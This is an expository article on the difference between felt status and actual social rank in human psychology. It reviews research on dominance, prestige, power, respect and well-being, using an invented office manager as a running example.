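# Felt Status and Actual Social Rank in Human Psychology

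## What rank, status, power and felt status mean

Social rank is a person's position relative to others in a group or society. Felt status is the person's own sense of where they stand and how much others respect them. Everyday English uses "status" for both, so it is easy to assume they are the same. The scientific study of rank goes back to 1922, when Thorleif Schjelderup-Ebbe published his work on pecking orders in domestic hens.

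Magee and Galinsky (2008), in *Social Hierarchy*, define a hierarchy as a rank order of people or groups along a dimension they value. The order may be explicit, as on an organisation chart, or taken for granted. People can be ranked on several dimensions at once, so the same person can be near the top of one order and near the bottom of another.

In an invented example, a man manages the regional office of a building-supplies company because his uncle, who owns it, gave him the job. He sets the shifts, approves the bonuses and decides whom to let go, and he often shouts at people in front of their colleagues. Nobody contradicts him, but the staff don't think much of him. They take their technical questions to a woman in the stockroom, and they do impressions of him when he is out of the building. Because meetings go quiet when he speaks and people laugh at his jokes, he concludes that they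 admire him.

### The kinds of actual rank

Actual rank is a person's position as set by how others treat or regard them, or by what they control, regardless of what the person believes about it. Whether the manager ranks high depends on which kind of actual rank we mean.

Dominance is rank that rests on force, threat or intimidation, so that others yield out of fear. It depends on who gives way to whom, which biologists can observe directly in animals. *DomArchive* (Strauss, DeCasien and colleagues, 2022) contains a hundred years of such records in 436 datasets on 135 species, most of them square tables with winners in the rows and losers in the columns. The winner of an encounter is the animal whose opponent submits or moves away. Two animals have a dominance relationship when the same one usually yields, so a single encounter is weak evidence of one. By this test the manager is dominant,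 since the other person backs down in any disagreement at the office.

The manager's shouting alone would not have made him dominant, because dominance requires that the intimidation work. If the staff had laughed at him on his first morning, the same temper would have gained him no influence. Cheng, Tracy and colleagues (2013), in *Two Ways to the Top*, criticize some earlier laboratory studies on this point. In those studies, an actor behaved in a domineering way and the participants resisted or had nothing to fear. The researchers concluded that coercion earns no influence, but they had tested only attempted dominance.

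Prestige is rank based on deference that others give freely, usually for skill, knowledge or generosity. The woman in the stockroom has prestige, while the manager has almost none. Tracy and Witkower (2026), in *The interpersonal and intrapsychic functions of the pride expression*, treat prestige and dominance as two distinct forms of high rank.

Sociometric status is the respect and admiration a person receives from the people in their own group. It is very close to prestige, and Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015), in *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?*, treat the two terms as synonyms. On their account, people grant status to someone who seems to have qualities that would help them reach their own goals and seems willing to use those qualities on their behalf. A man who projects confidence in skills he lacks can receive high status, because the group responds to what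 it perceives. Magee and Galinsky likewise observe that an accomplishment leaves a status hierarchy unchanged if nobody notices it or thinks better of the person for it. Sociometric status is also specific to a group, so the same woman can have a great deal of it at work and little in her family. The manager has very little in his own office because his staff have little respect or admiration for him.

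Power is control over resources or outcomes that other people care about. Magee and Galinsky locate power in the person who holds it, whereas status "exists entirely in the eyes of others". They call power more objective than status because an observer who knows what each party values can work out who depends on whom. The manager has a lot of power, but more over some people than others. A clerk who needs the overtime depends on him heavily, while a driver with a better offer from a competitor hardly depends on him. An employee who doesn't want to work on his showcase project loses nothing when he leaves her off it. The woman in the stockroom has some power over him if he cannot run the stock system without her.

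Power and dominance overlap in this man, because people fear him partly for his control over their wages. But Cheng and colleagues note that power in this sense usually comes with a formal position, while dominance does not require one. A group of friends with no leader or budget can still have a member whom the others are afraid to cross.

Socioeconomic status is a person's standing based on education, income and occupation. Anderson and colleagues note that it can be assessed from a bank statement or a résumé, without asking colleagues for their opinion. The manager has a degree and a good salary, so his socioeconomic status is fairly high. That may bring him respect at his golf club but not in the warehouse. Anderson and colleagues cite a 1954 study of a university research group in which income was unrelated to status, and members gained status mainly through technical skill.

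Mahadevan, Gregg and Sedikides (2022) note that class, power and status tend to rise and fall together across people, as one would expect if respected people get promoted and promoted people gain some respect. Someone like the manager is therefore less common than a boss who has both power and a decent reputation, but still common enough that Anderson and colleagues use nearly the same example, a supervisor who got his job through nepotism and whose subordinates do not respect him.

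Rank, status and power are easy to confuse because different fields use the words differently. According to a comparison by Cheng and colleagues, "status" means respect and admiration in social psychology, is interchangeable with dominance and power in personality psychology, and usually refers to success in fights and threats in biology. A finding about "status" can therefore concern respect in one field and fear in another. The review *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* notes that almost no brain-imaging study of humans separates freely given deference from rank in general, so evidence about rank does not necessarily apply to being respected.

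### How a person can be wrong about it

The manager's felt status is high because he mistakes fear for admiration. His belief is sincere, and he has some evidence for it, since either one could produce quiet meetings and laughter.

Magee and Galinsky describe status hierarchies as primarily subjective because they consist of opinions. A person's sociometric status depends on other people's opinions, so the person can be wrong about it, just as a singer can be wrong about how popular a song is with listeners. Members of a group also tend to agree about who stands where, which gives the person something definite to be right or wrong about.

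Besides felt status, psychologists study the sense of power, which *It's All About Power*, following earlier work, describes as a perception of one's capacity to influence others. This sense can also differ from a person's formal position. For example, an employee with no formal authority may end up making the decisions in a negotiation and feel powerful while doing so. The manager's sense of power is accurate, since he believes that people will do what he tells them, and they will. He is wrong only about why they do it, and so about what they think of him. Each kind of felt rank needs to be checked against its own kind of actual rank, because someone who judges one correctly can still misjudge another.

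### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Felt status and actual rank are not the same thing, because they can differ. *Misperceiving Your Place* (Anderson and Spataro, 2005) discusses how people judge their own place in a hierarchy as too high or too low. If "status" meant only the feeling, we would need another word for what staff think of their manager, and the two could still differ.

Whether felt status tracks actual rank is a separate question from whether they are the same thing, and even close tracking would not make them identical. Felt status can change while rank stays the same. For example, an assistant's flattery can raise a manager's opinion of his own standing without changing what his colleagues think of him. A strong correlation between felt status and rank can also hide a consistent error, just as a thermometer that always reads three degrees too high still rises and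 falls with the temperature of the room.

Felt status can change actual rank, unlike a thermometer reading, which does not change the temperature of the room. Someone who feels respected may act confidently, and groups sometimes grant status to confident people. Felt status and rank therefore influence each other, but they remain distinct, and how accurately people perceive their own standing has to be measured. *Knowing your place* (2006), a pair of studies of face-to-face groups, found that people were rather accurate, though they tended to underestimate their standing slightly.

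Neither of the earlier answers settles whether people want real respect or the feeling of having it. Even if felt status always matched real respect, a person could want the respect and value the feeling only as a sign of it, or want the feeling and value the respect only as the usual way to get it. As long as the two rise and fall together, both people behave alike. The manager, however, feels admired by staff who do not admire him. He has what he wanted if he wanted to feel admired, but if he wanted their admiration, he has failed without knowing it.

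Researchers can blur these questions even when they define their terms clearly. Anderson and colleagues define status as something other people give, and write that it "lives" in the minds of others. Yet their review includes studies of self-reported status alongside studies of peer ratings, because they consider self-perceptions highly accurate. This is a reasonable way to estimate rank, but it causes a problem in the study of motives and well-being. If people who report high status are happier, the cause may be the respect they receive or their belief that they receive it, and researchers cannot tell which from self-reports alone.

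### Four combinations

Felt status and rank can each be high or low, which gives four combinations. Here, rank means sociometric status. A surgeon whose colleagues bring her their hardest cases, and who knows why they do, is high on both. A new choir member who has noticed that nobody takes up their suggestions is low on both. The manager has low rank and high felt status. The woman in the stockroom may well have high rank and low felt status, since half the building relies on her judgement but she thinks people ask her because her desk is nearest the door.

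According to Anderson and Spataro, group members may jointly punish a person who overestimates his place, while a person who underestimates hers may leave her influence unused and eventually lose the standing she had. The manager's power probably protects him from such punishment. People who depend on him for their shifts cannot easily challenge him, so they mimic him in private, and he sees nothing that would correct his belief.

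The same man has a different combination of actual and felt rank if we measure rank by power. Both are high, since he controls a good deal and knows it. A claim that someone's sense of standing is inflated therefore means little unless we specify the kind of rank.

### How researchers measure each one

Observers can measure dominance by counting contests and noting who yields, as Schjelderup-Ebbe did with hens. Adults at work seldom fight, so researchers often ask about fear instead. In the round-robin method that Cheng and colleagues used, every member of a group rates every other member on statements such as "I'm afraid of him/her", which indicates dominance, and "I respect and admire him/her", which indicates prestige. A person's standing on each is the average of the others' ratings, adjusted for raters who score everyone high or low.

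The same procedure yields peer-rated status, the average standing that the other members of a group give a person, which is the usual measure of sociometric status. Researchers may ask about status directly or about something closely related, such as respect or leadership. In one study that Anderson and colleagues cite, peer ratings of respect and status correlated at 0.838, where 1 is a perfect correlation; in another, ratings of leadership and status correlated at 0.804. Researchers can take income, schooling and occupation from records. To measure power, they need to list who controls what and who needs it. They often use formal job rank as a shortcut, but Anderson and colleagues advise caution because a high post usually brings both power and respect, so researchers cannot easily tell which of them caused an effect.

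Felt status leaves no such outside trace, so researchers ask people to report it. On the MacArthur scale, a common measure of subjective social status, people mark their own place on a ten-rung ladder. What the ladder represents varies between studies. In *Automated Inference of Social Anxiety From Behavior in Social Virtual Reality*, participants placed themselves by income, education and occupation relative to their community. In *Interplay of mental state, personality, and popularity among peers in shaping belongingness*, a study of first-year students, the top rung stood for the most respected students. The manager might well mark the eighth rung on either ladder, which would be about right for income and schooling but far too high for respect.

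## Dominance and prestige as two kinds of rank

### How animals settle rank

Pairs of Schjelderup-Ebbe's hens formed stable dominance relationships. When observers combine such relationships, they often find a linear order, in which A outranks C if A outranks B and B outranks C. *Dominance in Humans* (Zeng, Cheng and Henrich, 2022) cites such orders in a very wide range of species, including chimpanzees, bonobos and humans.

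Biologists infer the dominance order from which animal keeps the food after a dispute, who attacks whom, and who gives formal signals of submission, such as a chimpanzee's pant-grunt. These signs usually agree, but in some species they do not, and some biologists doubt that they all measure the same thing in those species. All of the signs are behavior between animals, so an observer can establish a hen's rank without knowing whether the hen has any sense of it.

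Game theory helps explain why an animal would settle for low rank. In the Hawk-Dove game, two animals meet over a resource, and each either fights for all of it (Hawk) or shares it peacefully (Dove). Two Doves take half each, and a Hawk that meets a Dove takes everything without a fight. Two Hawks fight, and the loser gets hurt. Suppose the resource is worth 4 points and an injury costs 10. Two evenly matched Hawks average −3 points each, since each is equally likely to gain 4 or lose 10. If each animal always plays the same way, the population settles where Hawks and Doves do equally well. With these numbers, that happens when 40 per cent of the animals are Hawks, and each animal averages 1.2 points per meeting.

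Animals that can switch between Hawk and Dove do better if they use a visible difference between them to choose which to play. Under what theorists call the bourgeois strategy, the animal that reaches the resource first plays Hawk and the latecomer plays Dove. Neither gets hurt, and an animal that arrives first half the time averages 2 points. A lone Hawk among such animals would average only 0.5 points and a lone Dove only 1, so neither strategy can spread.

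Size, a visible badge of physical condition, the outcome of earlier fights, and time spent in the group can all serve the same purpose as order of arrival. A settled order spares everyone from fighting, but it still depends on the threat of a fight. Subordinates also have some leverage. They can withhold grooming or help with hunting, gang up, or leave. Where they can do these things easily, high-ranking animals benefit less from their rank.

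### How rank could arise without threats

People also defer to those who pose no threat to them. In *The evolution of prestige*, Henrich and Gil-White (2001) explain this deference as a result of how people learn from each other.

Their argument starts with copying. Someone who works out alone how to make a good arrow will spend a long time and make many bad ones. Copying a person who already makes good arrows is much faster and wastes fewer attempts. Natural selection would therefore favour people who could recognise their most successful neighbours and copied them.

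To copy an arrow-maker accurately, however, a learner needs to spend time beside him watching his hands, and the arrow-maker has no reason to put up with everyone who wants this. Learners who flattered him and deferred to him would get closer and stay longer. The arrow-maker thus gained rank by trading access for deference, without threatening anyone.

Information suits such a trade because the person who gives it away still has it. The arrow-maker can teach a pupil and still know how to make arrows, whereas an animal that takes a carcass leaves less for the others. Zeng and colleagues think this difference separates prestige from dominance better than whether a person helps or harms others. A dominant person may also do favours, since he can then threaten to stop.

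When many people defer to someone skilled, others can use that deference as evidence of skill. A newcomer who cannot yet tell a good arrow from a poor one can still see whose company people seek, and can begin by copying that person. Henrich and Gil-White use this to explain why people prefer to learn from someone who seems generally popular. A person's prestige can also exceed their skill, because some admirers are only following other admirers.

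If people can gain rank through either dominance or prestige, those below them should behave differently in each case. They should keep away from someone they fear and seek out someone they want to learn from, but watch both. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people watch a prestigious person to learn and a dominant person in case he attacks, though they avoid staring at the dominant person when he can see them, because he might take it as a challenge.

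Prestige should lead to more imitation than dominance does. People who respect an expert copy her methods and move their own opinions towards hers, while people who fear a boss may obey him but privately disagree. If followers copy a leader's generosity along with her technique, prestige could also help a group to cooperate. Henrich, Chudek and Boyd (2015) explore this possibility with formal models in *The Big Man Mechanism*.

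The same reasoning suggests that people who obey because of a threat have no reason to continue once the person making it leaves, whereas people who have learned a technique keep it after their teacher has gone. While the manager of the building-supplies office is on holiday, his staff might well ignore his rule about lunch breaks, but they would probably keep labelling the shelves the way the woman in the stockroom taught them.

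### The Lost on the Moon experiment

Before 2013, some researchers held that groups of adults give influence only to members who seem competent and generous, while others held that influence goes mainly to people who intimidate. Cheng and colleagues asked whether both routes to rank could work at once in the same group.

The researchers assigned 191 students at the University of British Columbia to 36 same-sex groups of four to six strangers. Each student first ranked 15 items, such as oxygen tanks and signal flares, by how useful they would be after a crash landing on the moon. Each group then had 20 minutes to agree on a joint ranking, and a high score would earn every member $5. Afterwards the students rated one another on eight statements about dominance and eight about prestige.

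The researchers measured influence in three ways. Group members rated who had led the task, who had high status and who had received attention. Two outside observers watched the recordings and rated how influential each person was. The third measure, a behavioural one, compared each student's initial private ranking with the group's final ranking. The researchers took the difference in position for each of the 15 items, ignoring its direction, then added up the differences and made the total negative. For example, a student who put the oxygen tanks first lost two points if the group put them third. A score closer to zero meant that the group's final ranking was closer to the student's initial one.

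The table gives the correlations with each person's dominance and prestige, using the ratings by fellow group members.

| Outcome in the study by Cheng and colleagues | Dominance | Prestige |
|---|---|---|
| Influence, rated by group members | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Influence, rated by outside observers | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Influence on the group's final ranking | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Likability, rated by group members | −0.06 | 0.73 |
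| Likability, rated by outside observers | −0.18 | 0.38 |

Both dominant and prestigious people had influence. Dominance, or how much a group feared someone, was uncorrelated with prestige, or how much it respected them (0.01). In a model that included both, scoring one point above the group's average on dominance was associated with 1.06 more points of perceived influence on a seven-point scale, and one extra point of prestige with 1.03. Students high on both had no more influence than the two separate effects would predict, and the pattern was similar across groups.

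Group members liked the prestigious students but, on average, felt neutral about the dominant ones. According to Zeng and colleagues, women in the same data liked dominant women less (−0.24), while men did not like dominant men any less (0.08).

Dominance and prestige together explained 84 per cent of the variation in perceived influence but only 12 per cent of the variation in how close the group's final ranking came to a person's own. One likely reason for the gap is that the same people rated fear, respect and influence, and asking who "had high status" comes close to asking about rank twice. The outside observers' ratings avoid this overlap and still show effects of both dominance and prestige. The behavioural score also has a weakness, because a silent student who happened to share the majority's view would score well.

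There may also have been little fear to measure. The average dominance rating was 2.34 out of 7, and nobody in the room could fire anyone or dock their pay. The group members may have been rating something closer to pushiness than to menace. The study does show that pushy people can get their way among strangers without being liked or respected for it, but it was correlational, so it cannot prove that pushiness was the cause.

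In a second study, 59 other students wore an eye tracker while they watched six 20-second clips of three people from one of the groups. The researchers asked them to imagine being in the room and to consider whom they would want to work with. After controlling for speaking time and seating position, the researchers found that people were looked at for a total of 1.60 seconds longer for each extra point of perceived dominance and 1.94 seconds longer for each extra point of prestige. Sitting in the middle was associated with about six seconds more looking time.

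The viewers' ratings of the people on screen agreed well with ratings from people who had been in the room, with correlations of 0.79 for dominance and 0.66 for prestige, though only 12 people appeared in the clips. Two minutes of video was apparently enough to judge a person's dominance and prestige. The eye-tracking results confirm that dominant and prestigious people both attract attention, but they cannot show why. The people on screen could not see the viewers, so the viewers had no reason to avoid a dominant person's eyes.

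### Whether the ability to harm earns status

Durkee, Lukaszewski and Buss (2020), in *Psychological foundations of human status allocation*, question whether dominance is a separate route to status. A strong and forceful man can frighten the people around him, but he can also defend them against outsiders or stop someone from taking more than a fair share. They may give him status in return for this protection. Dominance would be a separate route if the ability to harm others raised a person's status even after accounting for the ability to benefit them.

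The researchers also separated ability from willingness, because a person may be able to hurt others but never do so. They used a list of 240 behaviours, traits and events, such as being physically strong, doing charity work and being mean to others. In an earlier project, 2,751 people in 14 countries, most of them students, had rated how much each item would raise or lower a person's "status and reputation" in the eyes of peers.

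Durkee and colleagues then recruited 515 Americans online and kept the 425 who passed their attention checks. Each participant rated all 240 items on one of four questions: whether someone described this way would be an asset to other people, would sacrifice their own welfare for others, could harm and punish others, or would use aggression and intimidation to get their way.

Each of the four qualities was associated with higher status when considered alone. When the researchers put all four into one model, ability and willingness to benefit others each kept a clear association with status, with standardized coefficients between 0.28 and 0.60. The ability to impose costs kept a small association for men (0.11), but the estimate for women (0.06) could not be reliably distinguished from zero. Willingness to impose costs had no reliable association with status for men (0.06) or women (−0.01).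 Going by these results, a man's willingness to intimidate people does not raise his status unless it also makes him useful to them.

Cheng, Tracy and Henrich (2021), who defend the two-route account, replied in a letter, *Dominance is necessary to explain human status hierarchies*. Zeng and colleagues summarise the letter's objections in their review, and one is statistical. If mostly the same traits suggest that a person can help and that he can harm, the data contain few cases that separate the two, and a regression cannot reliably estimate the effect of each. Zeng and colleagues add that studies of real groups usually find little or no correlation between dominance and prestige, or a negative one, so the overlap may have come from the questionnaire.

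They also object to the wording, because the phrase "status and reputation" already suggests prestige, and some of the translations used a word for reputation or even for prestige itself. When Cheng and her co-authors reanalysed the data to deal with the statistical problem, they found that dominance played an important role, though a smaller one than prestige. Durkee and colleagues then ran their own reanalyses, reported in *Status foundations*, and again found that benefits predict status better.

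Both sides agree that people gain more status by conferring benefits than by imposing costs. They disagree about whether fear adds anything, and much of that disagreement comes from different meanings of "status". If it means a good reputation, intimidation unsurprisingly does not earn it, because people rarely think well of someone for frightening them. If it means getting one's way, the Lost on the Moon groups are better evidence, because their members had to reach a decision together. The raters in the 14 countries only judged written descriptions and did not have to decide whether to give way to anyone.

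Zeng and colleagues point to outcomes outside the laboratory. In small-scale societies, dominant men are more likely to win disputes, and in a survey of ethnographic records, coercive authority contributed to leadership in 59 per cent of the traditional societies studied. They also reanalysed 46 studies from 33 non-industrial societies and found that both dominant and prestigious men had more surviving children, with effect sizes of 0.18 for dominance and 0.30 for prestige. But those studies measured dominance by men's physical formidability, and neighbours may value a formidable man as a protector, so the objection from Durkee and colleagues remains unanswered.

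### How neighbours treat dominant people

Anthropologists describe hunter-gatherer groups that restrain domineering members, first with criticism and ridicule and then, if necessary, with ostracism or execution. Redhead, Hurtado Manyoma and colleagues (2025), in *Social and economic consequences of prestige and dominance*, looked for a milder form of this in four rural Colombian communities. In their preprint, 496 people named the neighbours they considered prestigious or dominant and said whom they liked, trusted, distrusted and feared.

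The participants also played three games in which they could give coins to neighbours, take coins from them, or pay to reduce what a neighbour had. Players knew whose coins they were affecting, but the neighbours did not find out who had made each choice.

People gave more to those they saw as prestigious, took less from them and seldom paid to punish them. In three of the four communities, people were also somewhat more likely to give to those they saw as dominant and to name them as friends. But people feared and distrusted dominant individuals more and were more likely to punish them. In all but the coastal community, they were also more likely to take dominant individuals' coins. Across the three games, people with a reputation for prestige ended up with more from their neighbours, while those with a reputation for dominance ended up with less.

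The anonymity of the games matters because a dominant person could not retaliate, and many players took advantage of this. A dominant neighbour who judged his standing by how people treated him in person could have missed how they acted when he could not retaliate.

Dominant people may keep some of their friends through generosity. In the same three communities, they were more likely to give coins to the people who saw them as dominant, with correlations between 0.12 and 0.16. The corresponding correlations for prestige were between 0.40 and 0.65 across all four communities. In each community, Redhead and colleagues also found either no clear relationship between dominance and prestige or a negative one, which fits the near-zero correlation among the Canadian students.

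The highland community was the exception for giving and friendship, but it had only 45 participants, so a few unpopular people could have affected the result. Since the study took place at one point in time, it cannot show whether people punished their neighbours for being dominant or for something else about them.

### Whether dominance lasts

A group of strangers who meet for 20 minutes may not have time to resist a pushy member. Durkee and colleagues cite longitudinal research in which dominance predicted status in new groups at first but lost some of its effect over time, while prestige kept its effect. But Zeng and colleagues cite *Two ways to stay at the top*, by McClanahan, Maner and Cheng, which concluded that people can use either dominance or prestige both to gain rank and to keep it.

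Evidence from workplaces is also mixed. Zeng and colleagues cite a 14-year study in which aggressive behaviour was associated with more power. The study's title, however, states that selfish, combative and manipulative people have no advantage in pursuing power at work. Both findings could be true if such people's other habits offset the power they gain through aggression.

The ease of leaving may account for some of these differences. A student can avoid an overbearing classmate after the project ends, but a clerk who needs his wages has to keep working for an overbearing manager. Similarly, in the models of animal groups that Zeng and colleagues review, dominant animals can take less from subordinates that have somewhere better to go. On this view, how long dominance lasts depends partly on the alternatives open to subordinates.

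### Mistaking influence for respect

Most people can tell fear from respect when they observe others. Zeng and colleagues describe a study of British and Chinese children in which five-year-olds occasionally confused dominance with prestige, but ten-year-olds almost never did. It is harder for people to judge which kind of rank they hold themselves, because others pay attention to both dominant and prestigious people, and groups adopt the proposals of both.

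Influence is still some evidence of respect. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, students' perceived influence and prestige correlated at 0.57. But the published correlations imply that, among students with equal perceived influence, the more dominant ones tended to have less prestige, with a partial correlation of about −0.63. The reason is that a person who has a lot of influence without much respect has probably gained it through fear. Someone whom others obey therefore has better reason to think they respect him if they show no signs of fearing him.

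The same person can have both kinds of rank. A teacher who controls rewards and punishments may frighten some pupils and earn the respect of others. If she believes that her pupils respect her, she may be right about only some of them. In some societies, people both respect and fear their shamans.

Actual rank takes at least two forms, dominance and prestige, and a person's felt status can match one but not the other, as the manager's does.

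## Power, wealth and respect

A company can give someone power by changing their job title, but it cannot make colleagues respect them. Under Magee and Galinsky's distinction between power and status, a job can therefore have a lot of one and little of the other. *The destructive nature of power without status* (Fast, Halevy and Galinsky, 2012) gives airport security staff and reimbursement clerks as examples of power with little status. A clerk who approves travel claims can delay anyone's payment, but few people admire the job, even if the clerk does it very well.

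### Power without respect

Fast and colleagues expected people in jobs with power but little respect to treat others badly. They argued that being looked down on is unpleasant and can make people want to put others down to feel better about themselves. People with power can act on that impulse, while people with little power hold back because they might suffer for it.

To test this, the researchers varied power and respect separately. They told 213 undergraduates that each would work with an unseen fellow student at a virtual consulting firm. Some were Idea Producers and read that students admired the role. Others were Workers, who did menial jobs such as checking for typos, and read that students looked down on the role. Every participant then chose tasks that their partner would have to do to enter a draw for $50. In the low-power condition, a partner who disliked the tasks could remove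 the participant's name from the draw. In the high-power condition, the partner could not do this.

The list contained five demeaning tasks, such as barking like a dog, and five milder ones, such as telling a joke. The researchers had chosen the tasks using ratings by 58 other students. Participants with power but no respect chose an average of 1.12 demeaning tasks, compared with 0.67 for those with both power and respect. Among participants with little power, respect made no reliable difference.

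The gap between 1.12 and 0.67 is a little over a third of a standard deviation, and even the harshest group chose only about one demeaning task in five. The result comes from a single experiment, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about three times in a hundred. Fast and colleagues did not measure resentment, so their explanation remains a guess.

The participants knew that people looked down on their role, but the manager of the building-supplies office believes his staff admire him, so feeling looked down on cannot explain his shouting. Fast and colleagues suggest that flattery might soften people in roles like the participants'. Flattery need not involve real respect, so if it does soften them, their behaviour depends on how respected they feel.

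The three researchers later studied conflict at work with Eric Anicich. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2016) describes a vicious cycle in which people who mistreat their colleagues lose more of those colleagues' respect, feel more disrespected and get into further conflict. A manager who wrongly believed that his staff despised him could make the belief true by mistreating them.

### Fairness and the sense of power

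Steven Blader and his co-author Chen compared how power and status affect fairness in research published in 2012. NYU Stern, where Blader is a professor, describes their five experiments in *Prof. Steven Blader's research on the effects of status and power*. Participants took on various roles and received information about their characters' power and status. The school reports that participants with a heightened sense of power treated others less fairly, while those with a heightened sense of status treated them more fairly. The proposed reason is that people with high status want to keep it and treating others unfairly puts it at risk, whereas someone who controls a budget still controls it after treating people unfairly.

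The two sets of experiments gave different results for the effect of power on its own. Blader and Chen found that power made people less fair. In the experiment by Fast and colleagues, powerful participants in an admired role were no more demeaning than participants with little power. Both results could be right, since a person can treat others unfairly without humiliating them.

Blader and Chen suspect that companies make managers less fair by focusing them on headcount, budgets and bonuses. NYU Stern reports that they expect a better effect from focusing managers on what colleagues think of them. Both ideas go beyond the evidence from experiments with assigned roles. A manager who misjudges what colleagues think of him might also see no need to change.

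Having power and feeling powerful can have different effects too. In *Power and Overconfident Decision-Making*, another of Fast's papers, power made people overconfident only if it made them feel powerful. The effect disappeared when they were not thinking about their power, or when the researchers made them feel incompetent in the area where they held it.

### Respect, income and well-being

Wealth and respect also do not always go together, and psychologists have compared how well each predicts happiness. Within a country, income and education predict well-being only weakly. Anderson, Kraus and colleagues proposed in *The Local Ladder Effect* (2011; published 2012) that respect in face-to-face groups matters more, because people compare themselves mainly with those around them. They quote Bertrand Russell's observation that beggars envy more successful beggars, not millionaires.

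People seem to judge their standing among those nearby separately from their standing in general. *Subjective Social Status and Well-Being* (2015) asked participants to compare themselves with various groups, and their answers formed two clusters, one for broad groups and one for local ones.

Anderson and colleagues ran four studies. In each, they combined participants' satisfaction with life and their positive and negative emotions into one well-being score.

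The first study covered student groups such as sororities and officer-training units. Members rated how much each of the others was respected, admired and looked up to. In two of the 14 groups, members hardly agreed in their ratings, so the researchers dropped those groups and analysed the remaining 80 students. Their measure of sociometric status averaged the peer ratings, the students' ratings of their own status, and the number of leadership posts each student had held. Students who scored one standard deviation higher on this measure had well-being about 0.35 standard deviations higher. Family income relative to the rest of the group had almost no relationship with well-being (0.02).

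In the second study, 315 Americans recruited online rated the respect they received in their three most important groups. These ratings again predicted well-being better than socioeconomic status did, even after the researchers controlled for extraversion. The link between respect and well-being became much weaker when they also controlled for how powerful people felt in those groups, and it was no longer reliable when they controlled for how accepted people felt instead. Anderson and colleagues conclude that respected people are happier because they feel more powerful and more accepted. But participants rated their own respect, power, acceptance and happiness, so someone with a generally positive view of life would score high on all four.

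The fourth study followed 116 business students from a month before graduation to nine months after it. Their happiness tended to rise if they felt more respected in their new workplace than they had among their classmates, and to fall if they felt less respected. Average household income meanwhile rose from the $35,001–50,000 bracket to the $75,001–100,000 bracket, but income did not reliably predict well-being once the researchers accounted for respect. The students reported respect and happiness at the same time, so the study cannot show which changed first.

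In the third study, an online experiment, the researchers showed 228 people a ten-rung ladder and asked them to compare themselves with people at the very top or the very bottom, then imagine meeting one of them. The ladder represented respect, admiration and influence for some participants, and money, education and jobs for others. Comparing oneself with people at the bottom should make one's own position feel higher. Participants who did this on the respect ladder reported greater well-being than those who compared themselves with people at the top. On the money ladder, the direction of comparison made no difference to well-being, although it changed where people placed themselves about as much as on the respect ladder.

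### Respect, income and self-esteem

Self-esteem, a person's evaluation of themselves, is narrower than well-being, which covers their whole life, including work, health and family. In *Self-Esteem as a Hierometer*, Mahadevan, Gregg and Sedikides (2021) asked whether self-esteem depends more on wealth or on respect. They were testing a theory that self-esteem tracks a person's status, and they expected money, education and a good job to raise self-esteem mainly by earning respect.

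They had some reason to expect this. In experiments they cite, pedestrians were more likely to follow someone into traffic if the person wore a suit rather than dirty, casual clothes. Other research found that people in 20 countries saw high-status social groups as more competent.

Mahadevan and colleagues ran five studies with 2,018 adults in the United States. In the first, 570 people placed themselves on six ladders, three for education, money and jobs, and three for how respected, admired and important they thought they were. They also completed two standard self-esteem questionnaires. Scores on the more widely used questionnaire correlated at 0.39 with socioeconomic status and at 0.53 with felt respect. Socioeconomic status and felt respect correlated with each other at 0.51.

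Some of the gap came from measurement, because education, money and jobs do not always go together. This made the socioeconomic score less consistent and lowered its correlation with self-esteem. After a correction for this inconsistency, the correlations were 0.53 for socioeconomic status and 0.61 for felt respect.

The researchers then ran a mediation test to estimate how much of the link between socioeconomic status and self-esteem passes through felt respect. People one standard deviation higher in socioeconomic status felt, on average, 0.51 standard deviations more respected. Among people of equal socioeconomic status, those who felt one standard deviation more respected had, on average, self-esteem 0.45 standard deviations higher. Multiplying the two figures gives 0.23, the part of the original 0.39 link that passes through felt respect, which leaves 0.16 that does not.

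In the reverse order, with respect leading to socioeconomic status and then to self-esteem, only 0.08 of the link passed through socioeconomic status. Mahadevan and colleagues also found that their preferred order fitted the data far better, but this adds little because the models they compared had no direct path from the first variable to self-esteem. Comparing such models always favours putting the stronger correlate of self-esteem in the middle, whatever causes what. The data would look much the same if people who like themselves tend to assume that others respect them.

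The second study, with 552 people, added an objective measure of socioeconomic status. Participants reported their schooling, income and occupation, and eight coders rated how prestigious each occupation was. The objective score correlated with self-esteem at 0.28 and with felt respect at 0.57. Controlling for five broad personality traits lowered these correlations to 0.20 and 0.40, so personality explains only part of each link. Felt respect accounted for about half of the link between objective status and self-esteem.

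Mahadevan and colleagues use their account to explain why wealth is only weakly related to self-esteem in children but moderately so in adults. Children's money comes from their parents, so their classmates may not respect them for it. The same could be true in the sororities and other student groups in the first local-ladder study, where family income hardly predicted well-being.

### What the experiments changed

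The other three studies by Mahadevan and colleagues were experiments. In Study 3, 221 people compared themselves with those at the top or bottom of a ladder of money, education and jobs, much as in the local-ladder experiment. Although nobody's income changed, people who compared themselves with the bottom placed themselves higher than those who compared themselves with the top (5.54 versus 4.92 on ten rungs), felt more respected (2.99 versus 2.71 out of 5) and had higher self-esteem at that moment (6.07 versus 5.59 out of 8). The effect on self-esteem was small, about 0.28 standard deviations, and was statistically mediated by felt respect.

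Study 4 changed felt respect directly. The researchers asked 144 people to write for at least two minutes about a part of their lives in which others respected and admired them, or one in which others did not. Self-esteem averaged 6.48 out of 8 among those who wrote about being respected and 5.40 among the rest, a difference of about 0.62 standard deviations. Some of this difference may have come from other things people remembered. Someone who recalls colleagues ignoring her after a botched presentation also recalls the botched presentation, which could lower her self-esteem whatever her colleagues thought.

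In Study 5, Mahadevan and colleagues tested whether socioeconomic status raises self-esteem by making people feel respected. If it does, making everyone feel respected should weaken the link between status and self-esteem. They give the analogy that if rain makes people sad by making the day dark, bright indoor lighting should weaken the link between rain and sadness.

The researchers divided 531 people into three groups. One group wrote about being respected, another wrote about not being respected, and a control group did neither. In the control group, each extra rung on the socioeconomic ladder was associated with 0.40 more points of self-esteem. The figure was lower, as predicted, among those who wrote about being respected (0.20). Among those who wrote about not being respected, it was 0.44, which was not reliably different from the control group.

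Mahadevan and colleagues give less weight to the 0.44 because the writing task did not work as intended. It was supposed to make people's felt respect more similar, but recalling disrespect made their felt respect more varied. This is a fair reason to discount the result, but then only one of the two comparisons supports the prediction.

### Whose opinion counted as respect

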